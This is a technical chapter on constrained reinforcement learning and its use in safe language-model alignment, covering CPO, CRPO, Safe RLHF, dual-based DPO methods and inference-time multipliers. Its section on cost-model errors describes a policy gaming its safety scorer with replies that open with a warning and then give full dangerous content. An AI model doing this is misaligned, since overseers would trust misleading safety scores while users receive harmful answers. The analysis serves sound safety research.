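A fixed penalty requires the designer to choose a weight and then see what level of safety results, whereas a constraint lets the designer set the level and has the algorithm find the weight. Paternain and colleagues argue that the level is often much easier to specify. Both approaches trace the same Pareto front, but on a flat face of the front, a limit can single out a point that no weight can, such as the 60/40 mixture.

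A fixed weight on safety and a constraint on safety are sensitive to different errors in the reward scores. If the helpfulness scores double, a fixed weight of 1 on safety makes A the best reply, whereas under a constraint the multiplier rises to 2 and the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to every safety score has no effect under a fixed weight but can disable a constraint. If every safety score rises by 100, for example, every reply meets the limit of 4. A limit therefore needs a score with a meaningful zero, such as the share of replies that human reviewers judge harmful.

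The designer also has to know that the limit is achievable, ideally with some margin, because the margin determines how large the multiplier may have to become. A penalty has no such requirement. A constraint also does not reward safety beyond the limit. Under the constraint, a policy worth (6, 4) ranks above one worth (5.9, 9), although most people would give up a tenth of a point of helpfulness for five points of safety. A designer who would make that trade can combine the two approaches by keeping a small fixed weight on safety in the main objective.

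Because the limit applies to average safety, the best policy in the example gives A, the reply with zero safety, 60% of the time. To prevent this, the developer can constrain how often such replies occur. If A may appear in at most 5% of cases, the problem is still a constrained Markov decision process, with a reward of 1 for every reply other than A and a lower limit of 0.95 on the average reward. The best policy then gives C 95% of the time and A 5% of the time, for a helpfulness of 4.3.

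## Handling constraints without multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier changes gradually, so it can still be too low when the policy breaks a limit and too high after the policy is back within it. Other methods set each constraint's weight from scratch at every update, using the current gradients and the policy's current distance from the limit. Some compute multipliers to do this but discard them after each step.

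### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) looks for the best small step that keeps the policy within its limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built it on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. If $\Delta$ is the change in parameters, CPO solves

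$$\max_\Delta\ g_1\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\theta)+g_i\cdot\Delta\ge b_i\ \text{ for } i\ge2,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta.$$

The gradients accurately predict how the objectives will change only for short steps. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities, using a second-order approximation to the KL divergence. The number $\delta$ determines the size of the *trust region*, the set of allowed steps.

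Take the earlier gradients $g_1=(4,0)$ for the reward and $g_2=(-1,1)$ for safety, and allow any step of length up to 0.1. CPO's step then depends on the policy's current safety:

| Current safety | Step | Change in reward | Change in safety | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 above the limit | (0.100, 0) | +0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 above | (0.091, 0.041) | +0.36 | −0.05 | 1.24 |
| at the limit | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.28 | 0 | 2.00 |
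| 0.05 below | (0.041, 0.091) | +0.16 | +0.05 | 2.76 |
| 0.20 below | (−0.071, 0.071) | −0.28 | +0.14 | none |

The multiplier is the weight on $g_2$ relative to $g_1$. In the bottom row, no allowed step can bring the policy back within the limit, because the best one raises safety by only 0.14. CPO then takes a recovery step, which raises safety as fast as possible, regardless of the effect on reward.

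*GUARD* (2023), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, describes a variant called PCPO, which first takes the best step for the reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint. When the policy starts 0.05 above the limit, an ordinary projection gives the step (0.075, 0.025), which raises the reward by 0.30, slightly less than CPO's 0.36.

### What CPO guarantees

CPO predicts the new policy's safety from the situations that the old policy visits, but the new policy may visit different ones. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. They first derive a cautious update that charges for every change in the policy. If training starts within the limits, this update stays within them and never lowers the reward. Its steps are very small when the discount factor is close to 1, so CPO uses a trust region instead, which leaves a weaker guarantee:

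$$J_i(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ b_i-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage on objective $i$. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_i=0.1$, the bound allows a shortfall of 140. If safety rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible shortfall.

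The bound also assumes that CPO solves the original trust-region problem, not the linearised one, with exact expectations. In practice, CPO estimates gradients from samples and solves the linearised problem approximately. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold, but those estimates come from the old policy's data. *CSPO* (2026) says that CPO's step "enforces feasibility at each iteration", which overstates the guarantee. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) more accurately describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation.

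In simulation, CPO did much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues rewarded robots for running in a wide circle but confined them to a narrower area, or rewarded them for collecting apples but required them to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit, while a primal-dual method with the same trust-region updates often over- or under-corrected. A four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method roughly met its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced the reward.

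Most of these runs constrained a stricter cost, which was the original cost plus the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This safety margin offset almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without it, CPO slightly exceeded the limit on the original cost.

### CRPO and the switching rule

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced *constraint-rectified policy optimisation* (CRPO), which has a simpler rule. Before each update, it estimates every constrained objective. If every estimate is at least $b_i-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, CRPO takes an ordinary step to improve the reward and adds the current policy to a list. Otherwise, it picks one violated constraint and takes a step to improve only the corresponding objective. At the end, it returns a random policy from the list.

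Suppose a model gives reply A with probability $p$ and otherwise B, and its average safety must be at least 4. Let the tolerance be 0.1, let each update change $p$ by 0.02, and start from $p=0.5$. CRPO raises $p$ to 0.62, where safety is 3.8, and then steps back to 0.60 because safety is below the tolerated 3.9. From then on it alternates between these two values of $p$, whereas a primal-dual method that fully re-optimises the policy jumps between always giving A and always giving B.

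Errors in the safety estimate can trigger the wrong kind of update. With a standard error of 0.2, CRPO would wrongly take a safety step at $p=0.60$ about 31% of the time. At $p=0.62$, it would miss the violation just as often.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with softmax policies, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of updates. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many updates, and each update needs up to about four times as many steps to estimate the policy's values, so the total number of steps can rise about sixteenfold.

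The reward guarantee holds on average over the random choice from the list, but every policy on the list meets each limit to within the tolerance and the estimation error. A policy drawn at random from those saved by a primal-dual method need not meet the limits. In the earlier example, it could be a model that always gives A.

Xu and colleagues also cover policies and value estimates that use wide two-layer networks. The networks add an error that shrinks as $\text{width}^{-1/8}$, so halving the error takes a network 256 times as wide. Apart from this error, CRPO's violation bound shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, much faster than the $T^{-1/4}$ rate then known for a primal-dual method. The primal-dual method that Xu, Ganesh and colleagues analysed in 2025 also reaches $T^{-1/2}$, though for long-run average rewards.

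The CRPO experiments used two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. Over ten seeds, CRPO kept the costs close to their limits. The primal-dual method, using the best multiplier step size the researchers found, also met the limits in the end. It took longer and earned less reward because it enforced the constraints sometimes too strongly and sometimes too weakly.

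### Combining reward and safety gradients

A reward step can undo the previous safety step when the two gradients conflict. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents PCRPO, which replaces CRPO's sharp switch with a band around the limit. The algorithm improves only reward when the policy is safer than the band, and only safety when the policy is less safe than the band. Inside the band, it averages the two gradients, first projecting each against the other, as PCGrad does, if they conflict. In the running example, the projected step improves both objectives, whereas a pure reward step would lower safety at a rate of 4.

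A fixed band can stop training too early. In the model that chooses between A and B, the two gradients always point in opposite directions, so both projected gradients are zero. With a limit of 4 and a band from 3 to 5, a model that starts out very safe would stop soon after its safety fell below 5, although it could still become more helpful. A model that starts out unsafe would stop soon after its safety reached 3, while it still violated the limit. The convergence result doesn't cover this case because it requires the angle between the gradients to be less than 180 degrees.

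Gradually shrinking the band to zero avoids this problem. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, costs settled at the edge of the band when its width was fixed, and at the actual limit when the band shrank.

PCRPO had better rewards and costs than CRPO on a simulated walker and a humanoid that had to stand up. However, to encourage exploration, the researchers turned on safety optimisation only after 640,000 steps, so these results provide little evidence about safety early in training. On a separate benchmark with speed limits, PCRPO stayed safe on two robots where PPO with a Lagrange multiplier did not.

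### Several rewards with limits

With several rewards, the algorithm also has to balance them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this by turning the rewards into constraints as well. Its method, CoMOGA, first calculates how much each objective would improve if the step were chosen for that objective alone. For a maximum step size of $\varepsilon$, this improvement is $e_i=\varepsilon\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}$. CoMOGA then requires each objective to improve by $w_i e_i$, where $w_i$ is the objective's preference weight and the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1.

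CoMOGA adds the safety limits and looks for the smallest step that meets every requirement. If cost $k$ has a current value of $C_k$, a gradient of $c_k$ and a ceiling of $d_k$, the linearised problem is

$$\min_\Delta\ \Delta^\top H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i\cdot\Delta\ge w_ie_i\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad C_k+c_k\cdot\Delta\le d_k\ \text{ for all } k.$$

If the solution is longer than $\varepsilon$, CoMOGA shortens it to that length. If the current policy breaks a safety limit, CoMOGA drops the required improvements and solves for the safety limits alone.

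If the two running gradients are treated as rewards with equal preferences and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a full step for one objective alone would improve objective 1 by 0.40 or objective 2 by 0.14. The smallest step that achieves both improvements is (0.10, 0.24), which CoMOGA shortens to (0.038, 0.092). Each objective then gets 38% of its best possible improvement.

Suppose the example also has a cost that rises at a rate of 1 with the second parameter and can rise by only 0.2. The required improvements need that parameter to rise by 0.24, so the problem has no solution and CoMOGA makes no update, even though the shortened step would have kept the cost within its ceiling. The problem always has a solution when all the reward and cost gradients are linearly independent, which is more likely in a large network than with two parameters.

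CoMOGA serves different users by computing a separate update for each sampled preference and training one preference-conditioned policy to imitate the updated policies. Kim and colleagues prove that, for finite problems that meet Slater's condition, a modified version converges to a policy that no other policy satisfying the constraints dominates. The proof assumes that the policy settles because the step sizes shrink, but shrinking alone doesn't guarantee this. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the policy could keep moving.

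Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with LP3, an earlier method that adjusts the weights on constraints, and with PD-MORL and CAPQL, two multi-objective algorithms to which they added Lagrange multipliers. In two legged-robot tasks, each run with five seeds, the policy had to follow movement commands and save energy under limits on balance, body height and foot timing. In four navigation tasks, one or two robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. CoMOGA met every limit and had the highest hypervolume in all six tasks. LP3 and PD-MORL each broke a limit in at least one navigation task. CAPQL met the navigation limits but performed poorly with a single robot.

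CAGrad with Lagrange multipliers broke the body-height limit on the four-legged robot. On the two-legged robot, it met all the limits but had a much lower hypervolume than CoMOGA. Avoiding conflict between the rewards was therefore not enough. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume in only three of the six tasks without constraints, so its advantage was clearer when there were limits to meet. Kim and colleagues also warn that a method that never sacrifices one objective for another may cover only a narrow part of the Pareto front.

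*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CR-MOPO, which combines CRPO's switching rule with an update based on CAGrad. It improves the rewards together while the limits hold, and otherwise reduces one violated cost. For finite problems, its reward error and violations shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. On a simulated walker, it scored more than 800 for movement and 600 for height, while LP3 scored at least 250 for movement and about 800 for height. LP3 therefore did better on height, though the paper presents the result as a clear win for CR-MOPO.

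### Tuning and several constraints

Methods without persistent multipliers still have settings to tune, and they differ in how they handle several broken limits at once:

| Method | Main settings for constraints | When several limits are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | starting multipliers and their step sizes | raises a separate multiplier for each |
| CPO | trust-region size, safety margin | tries to restore all of them in one step |
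| CRPO | tolerance | improves one at a time |
| CoMOGA | maximum step size | tries to restore all of them in one step |

CRPO's tolerance is probably the easiest of these settings to choose. Xu and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked, whereas their primal-dual method was very sensitive to the multiplier's step size. CRPO also needs only one policy gradient per update, although it has to estimate every constrained objective. Fixing one violated limit can worsen another, though. CPO's main formula covers any number of limits, but Achiam and colleagues tested only one at a time and specified a recovery step only for a single limit.

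The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but harder to implement. The early comparisons with primal-dual methods may exaggerate the advantages of CPO and CRPO, because the primal-dual baselines used the plain multiplier update without PID damping.

### Violations during training and at the end

A method can return a safe policy after violating its limits many times during training. In the A-or-B example, CRPO's hard violation over 1,000 updates is about 100, compared with about 2,400 for the primal-dual method that re-optimised the policy in every round. Much of this difference comes from CRPO's smaller policy steps.

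The methods rank differently on average safety. CRPO alternates between safety scores of 4.0 and 3.8, so its long-run average is 3.9, slightly below the limit, while the primal-dual method's average approaches 4. Raising CRPO's limit to 4.2 would make it alternate between 4.2 and 4.0, for an average of 4.1. The developer has to choose this correction, whereas the primal-dual method corrects its average automatically.

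CRPO's theorem covers only a policy chosen at random from its list, whereas some primal-dual methods, such as C-PG by Montenegro and colleagues, now have guarantees for the final policy. A developer using CRPO can still test the policies on the list and deploy the best one, with enough data to measure their safety accurately.

In their CR-MOPO experiments, Gu and colleagues started safety training only after 40 epochs on most tasks and after 5 on one humanoid task, so the results cannot show which method is safest while learning. They also tested a version that treats safety as an extra objective even when the policy is within the limits. They expected this to keep the policy away from the boundary, where small errors cause violations.

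None of these methods prevents unsafe actions while the system explores, because they act on the expected total over many runs. For physical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate safeguards during training and deployment, such as a filter that overrides any action that would take the system out of a known safe region.

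## Constraints in language model alignment

Limiting a language model's harm requires a separate measure of harm and a threshold that separates safe replies from harmful ones. Ordinary reward models have no natural zero, so they don't provide this threshold. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected data that provided both the measure and the threshold, then trained a model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

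### Safe RLHF

Annotators first labelled each reply safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then compared replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions raised the rate of agreement between annotators to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

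The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $r$. The safety data train a *cost model* $c$, which gives more harmful replies higher scores, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big)+\log\sigma\big(z_1c(y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(z_2c(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful reply of the pair, and $z_i$ is +1 if annotators labelled reply $i$ harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, so that zero separates the two.

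Dai and colleagues start by requiring every reply to have a cost of at most zero. They note that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they constrain the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[c]+d\le0$. The margin $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in the last two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

The algorithm updates the multiplier on a logarithmic scale, using a moving average of recent costs:

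$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]+d\big).$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive, but $\lambda$ changes slowly when it is small. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an average cost 5 points over the limit, $\lambda$ takes about 45 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, compared with 5 for the ordinary update with the same step size. Between multiplier updates, PPO trains the policy on $r-\lambda c$, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's steps larger.

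Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new replies, had annotators label them, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. According to human labels, the share of harmful replies on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the model's rating rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to being preferred to the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

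These results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the later rounds also added prompts researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. A narrower experiment compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties on cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties sacrificed one objective for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for models that take images as well as text.

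### What the KL penalty changes

Safe RLHF has to train the policy to find out what a given multiplier does. With a KL penalty, a developer can work this out before training. Let $s$ be a safety score, such as the negative of the cost, and let $b$ be the lowest acceptable average. For one prompt and a fixed multiplier, define

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(y)+\lambda(s(y)-b)}{\beta}\Big),$$

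where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r+\lambda(s-b)$ and substituting the result into the Lagrangian gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\lambda(s-b)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z_\lambda-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The best policy for a fixed multiplier is therefore $\pi_\lambda$, which has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO. Averaging what remains over prompts gives the dual function,

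$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r+\lambda(s-b)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is the average safety of $\pi_\lambda$ minus $b$. Its curvature is the variance of safety under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. This is never negative, so raising $\lambda$ never lowers average safety. Solving the constrained problem therefore only requires finding the single value of $\lambda$ at which average safety equals $b$, or using $\lambda=0$ if the constraint already holds there.

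Suppose the replies A, B and C have helpfulness and safety scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the reference model is uniform, $\beta=5$, and average safety must be at least 4. Average safety is 1.8 with a multiplier of $\lambda=0$ and 4.7 with $\lambda=1$, so the multiplier that gives exactly 4 lies between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving the interval gives a safety of 3.0 at $\lambda=0.5$, then 3.8 at $\lambda=0.75$. The exact solution is $\lambda=1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac23\approx0.80$, at which the policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and has an average helpfulness of 5.5. Without the KL penalty, the best policy was 60% A and 40% B, with an average helpfulness of 6.

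The KL penalty removes the flat face, so training again with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.80 would lead to the same policy. This makes Safe RLHF's advantage over fixed penalties harder to interpret. If a multiplier settles at some value, a fixed penalty of that size has the same optimum, provided the two methods treat the KL term alike. The advantage may come from how the multiplier changed during training, or from gaps in the grid of fixed penalties, which had no values between 1 and 2.

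### One-shot dualisation

The dual function involves only replies from the reference model, so a developer can estimate it from a fixed set of samples. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train the language model only once. Its method, MoCAN, samples replies from the reference model, scores them for helpfulness and safety, and finds the multiplier that minimises the estimated dual. It then labels one reply in each pair as preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference in $r+\lambda s$, and trains on these artificial preferences with DPO.

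A second method, PECAN, doesn't need reward or safety models. It first uses DPO to train one model on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. The DPO formula then gives $\beta\ln(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as a score for objective $i$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

Such terms would distort an absolute limit, so Huang and colleagues require the new model's average safety to exceed the reference model's by at least a set margin. In the three-reply example, the reference model has a safety of 4.7, so the limit of 4 corresponds to a margin of about −0.7. A relative limit doesn't need a meaningful zero, but it depends on how safe the reference model is. If that model is very unsafe, even a large improvement may not make the new model safe enough.

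Huang and colleagues also point out that an earlier constrained version of DPO, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, lets the multiplier fall below zero. Suppose the limit in the example were 1. The policy trained without a constraint has an average safety of 1.8, which already meets the limit, so the multiplier should be zero. If it could be negative, it would settle at about −0.54, and training would reward the model for being less safe until its average safety fell to exactly 1.

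Huang and colleagues used Alpaca-7B in their experiments, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They estimated the dual from 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and tried eight safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The dual predicted the trained models' safety well, and the models nearly met their limits. But the same cost model measured safety before and after training, so the results are evidence that the optimisation worked and only indirect evidence that the replies were safe.

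As a separate check, GPT-4 Turbo compared the replies with Alpaca-7B's. In these comparisons, MoCAN gave a better trade-off than plain DPO and the first-round Safe RLHF model. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scores from the two DPO models.

The number of replies per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier at reasonably large margins, but with fewer than 100 replies per prompt the estimate was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because small samples miss rare safe replies. If 1% of the reference model's replies to a prompt are safe, ten samples miss all of them 90% of the time, and 128 samples miss them 28% of the time. The estimated dual then understates how much a given multiplier increases safety.

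### Applying the multiplier at inference time

The same calculation can steer a model without changing its parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called LARA, which finds the multiplier by binary search on a small set of calibration prompts and passes the score $r-\lambda c$ to an existing method for choosing replies. The simplest such method is *best-of-N*, which samples N replies from the frozen model and returns the one with the highest score.

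Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier exact for best-of-N, meaning that it solves the problem with a limit on average cost. That holds for the policy $\pi_\lambda$, but best-of-N generally follows a different policy because its rule doesn't contain $\beta$. In the three-reply example with $\lambda=0.80$, A has the highest combined score, followed by B and then C. Average safety is 3.8 under best-of-2 and 1.9 under best-of-4, both below the limit of 4 that $\pi_\lambda$ meets. The developer could instead pick one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. The resulting policy approaches $\pi_\lambda$ as N grows.

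LARA's estimated multiplier provably approaches the true one as the calibration set grows, but the constants in the bound are very large. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and multipliers up to 2, bringing one term of the bound down to 0.1 takes about 670 billion replies per prompt, so the practical case for LARA depends on its experiments.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harm labels. With best-of-N, multipliers smaller than the calibrated one led to costs above the limit, while larger ones met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calibrated value also met the limit on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. So the mismatch between best-of-N and $\pi_\lambda$ caused no visible problems in these tests.

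Separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the Llama replies to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier of 0.6 had the best trade-off among the inference-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-N similar ratings for helpfulness and similar ratings for harmlessness whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge conflates the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models. That is plausible, but the safety gain still lacks independent support. The models that showed a gain come from the same line of annotation work as BeaverTails, so they may miss the same things its annotations miss.

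LARA can also guide a model token by token, but then even the theory holds only approximately, because it must score unfinished replies. Two such methods, ARGS and PARGS, produced less helpful replies than the unmodified model. A third, CD-Q, did better according to the GPT judge. CD-Q trains a network to predict the eventual score from an unfinished reply, whereas ARGS scores unfinished replies with a model trained on complete ones.

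### Optimistic updates and preference bounds

One-shot dualisation assumes that the trained network can reach $\pi_\lambda$. If it can't, the precomputed multiplier may be wrong for that network, which is a reason to keep adjusting the multiplier during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proposes a method that predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to make the actual updates.

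If the algorithm can choose any distribution over replies, each update shrinks the distance from the policy and multiplier to the solution by at least a constant factor. The proof assumes bounded rewards, Slater's condition and a reference model that gives every reply at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the policy updates and on the minimum reply probability. With 100-token replies and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this minimum can't exceed about $10^{-450}$, so the theorem gives little idea of how close a real model would get.

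Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two replies, one more helpful and one safer. The constraint allows the policy to choose the more helpful reply at most 30% of the time, and the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary primal-dual method fails to converge, while the optimistic method settles at 30%. But the KL penalty also damps the ordinary method's oscillations. If the policy and multiplier update simultaneously, oscillations near the solution die out when the multiplier's step size is below $\beta/(0.3\times0.7)\approx0.24$. The optimistic method's advantage in this example is that it converges with larger steps.

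The test on Alpaca-7B also doesn't show how much optimism helps when both methods have well-tuned step sizes. Li and colleagues deliberately chose aggressive settings, with a policy learning rate about 5 times the one in Safe RLHF and a multiplier step at least 12 times as large. With these settings, the ordinary method ended with worse safety, while the optimistic one met the limit and kept competitive rewards. The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem, since it trained the policy with PPO and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier.

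*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* introduces MOPO, which maximises a primary objective while keeping secondary objectives above set levels. It uses pairwise preferences, without a score for each reply, and its updates have a closed form. The paper reports that models with several billion parameters trained with MOPO achieved higher rewards than the baselines and Pareto-dominated them. Pairwise preferences don't record how much safer one reply is than another, so a developer who cares about the severity of harm also needs scores or labels.

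### What an average limit allows

Even with the KL penalty, the best policy in the three-reply example gives A, the reply with zero safety, 45% of the time. The margin in Safe RLHF reduces this problem but does not remove it. If costs never fall below −10, the average can be −3 even when nearly 70% of replies are slightly harmful, provided the rest have a cost of −10.

Safe replies to some prompts can also offset unsafe replies to others. If 90% of prompts are harmless and their replies have a cost of −2, the replies to the other 10% can have a cost of 15 and the average is still −0.3. A *per-prompt limit* prevents this by requiring $\mathbb{E}[s\mid x]\ge b$ for every prompt $x$. Each prompt has its own multiplier, which is zero if the model is already safe enough on that prompt. The limit still allows unsafe replies to a prompt if other replies to it are safe enough, so it wouldn't change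 the three-reply example, which has only one prompt.

Other limits apply to the distribution of replies. A *tail-risk limit* sets a minimum for the average safety of the worst replies, such as the worst fifth. Chittepu and colleagues describe another method, RAD, which replaces the limit on average cost with a *dominance* constraint. In its simplest form, dominance over the reference model means that the share of replies below any given safety level is no larger than the reference model's. The strictest option is a limit on every reply. With the same uniform reference and $\beta=5$, the best policies are:

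| Limit on safety | A | B | C | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 4 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 5.5 |
| Dominance over the reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.7 |
| Worst fifth averages at least 3 | 5% | 29% | 66% | 3.1 |
| Every reply at least 4 | 0% | 31% | 69% | 2.8 |

Under dominance, the policy can't be more helpful than the reference model here, because A is the only reply that could raise helpfulness and the policy may not give it more often than the reference model does. The two stricter limits remove most or all of the unsafe replies but reduce helpfulness by about half. Training alone can't strictly enforce a limit on every reply, because a softmax model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. The developer also needs a filter that checks finished replies, and Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after generation.

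A model can meet any of these limits on a sample of replies by chance. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues also describe, requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence. It builds on the *Seldonian* framework, in which an algorithm returns a model only if the model passes a safety test on data kept out of training.

Such a test works poorly with a policy that exactly meets its limit, as the dual solution does when the constraint matters. A test with 95% confidence would reject such a policy about 95% of the time. In the three-reply example, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 4.2, so an average over 1,000 replies has a standard error of 0.13. To pass about 95% of the time, the policy would need a true average of roughly 4.4. Chittepu and colleagues suggest a related precaution for LARA, resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting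 multipliers. They offer this as a heuristic, without a proof.

### Errors in the cost model

All these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so the policy can satisfy them by producing replies that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Suppose the example has a fourth reply, D, that opens with a warning and then gives the full dangerous answer. Its helpfulness is 10 and its true safety is 0, but the warning leads the cost model to score its safety as 10. If the reference model gives D 1% of the time and each of the others 33%, the cost model's average error on the reference model's replies is only 0.1 points.

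Training for a measured safety of 4 makes D more common, because D appears excellent on both objectives. With $\beta=5$, its share rises to 6% and the true average safety is 3.4. With $\beta=2$, its share rises to 30% and the true average safety falls to 1.0, while the measured safety is still 4. A multiplier can't correct this, since it responds only to measured violations. A confidence test that uses the same cost model would not detect the problem either, however many replies it included.

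Huang and colleagues prove that the true safety of a model trained with their method falls short of the limit by at most a constant times the safety model's error. They define that error as the root mean square error in the score difference between two replies from the reference model. In the example, the error is 1.4 for both values of $\beta$, but the shortfall is 0.6 with $\beta=5$ and 3.0 with $\beta=2$. The constant therefore has to grow as the KL penalty weakens, so a safety model that is accurate on the reference model's replies does not guarantee a small shortfall.

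The KL penalty in Safe RLHF was weak by this standard. The algorithm used $\beta=0.1$ and charged half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost. For a fixed multiplier, its exact optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{2\,(r-\lambda c)}{\beta(1+\lambda)}\Big).$$

At the optimum with $\lambda=1$, a one-point advantage in $r-c$ would multiply a reply's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. PPO may stop well short of that optimum, but the penalty alone would do little to keep the policy away from replies that the cost model scores wrongly.

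Those mistakes were common. The first-round cost model correctly classified 96% of test replies as safe or harmful, but the next two classified only 85% and 86% correctly, by which time the data included replies from the trained models and prompts designed to provoke harm. Fitting a new cost model to the latest policy's replies in each round was probably Safe RLHF's best protection, because it gave annotators a chance to label replies like D before training made them more common. The fall in harmful replies to 2.5% is stronger evidence than the later tests of whether models met their limits, because people labelled the replies.

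Another defence is to train against the worst plausible error in the objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of possible objectives and looks for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the worst one. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the adversary picks the multipliers. For objectives with suitable curvature, the paper's algorithm approaches a stationary point at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ policy updates. The paper reports that the algorithm also converged in an experiment on language model safety.

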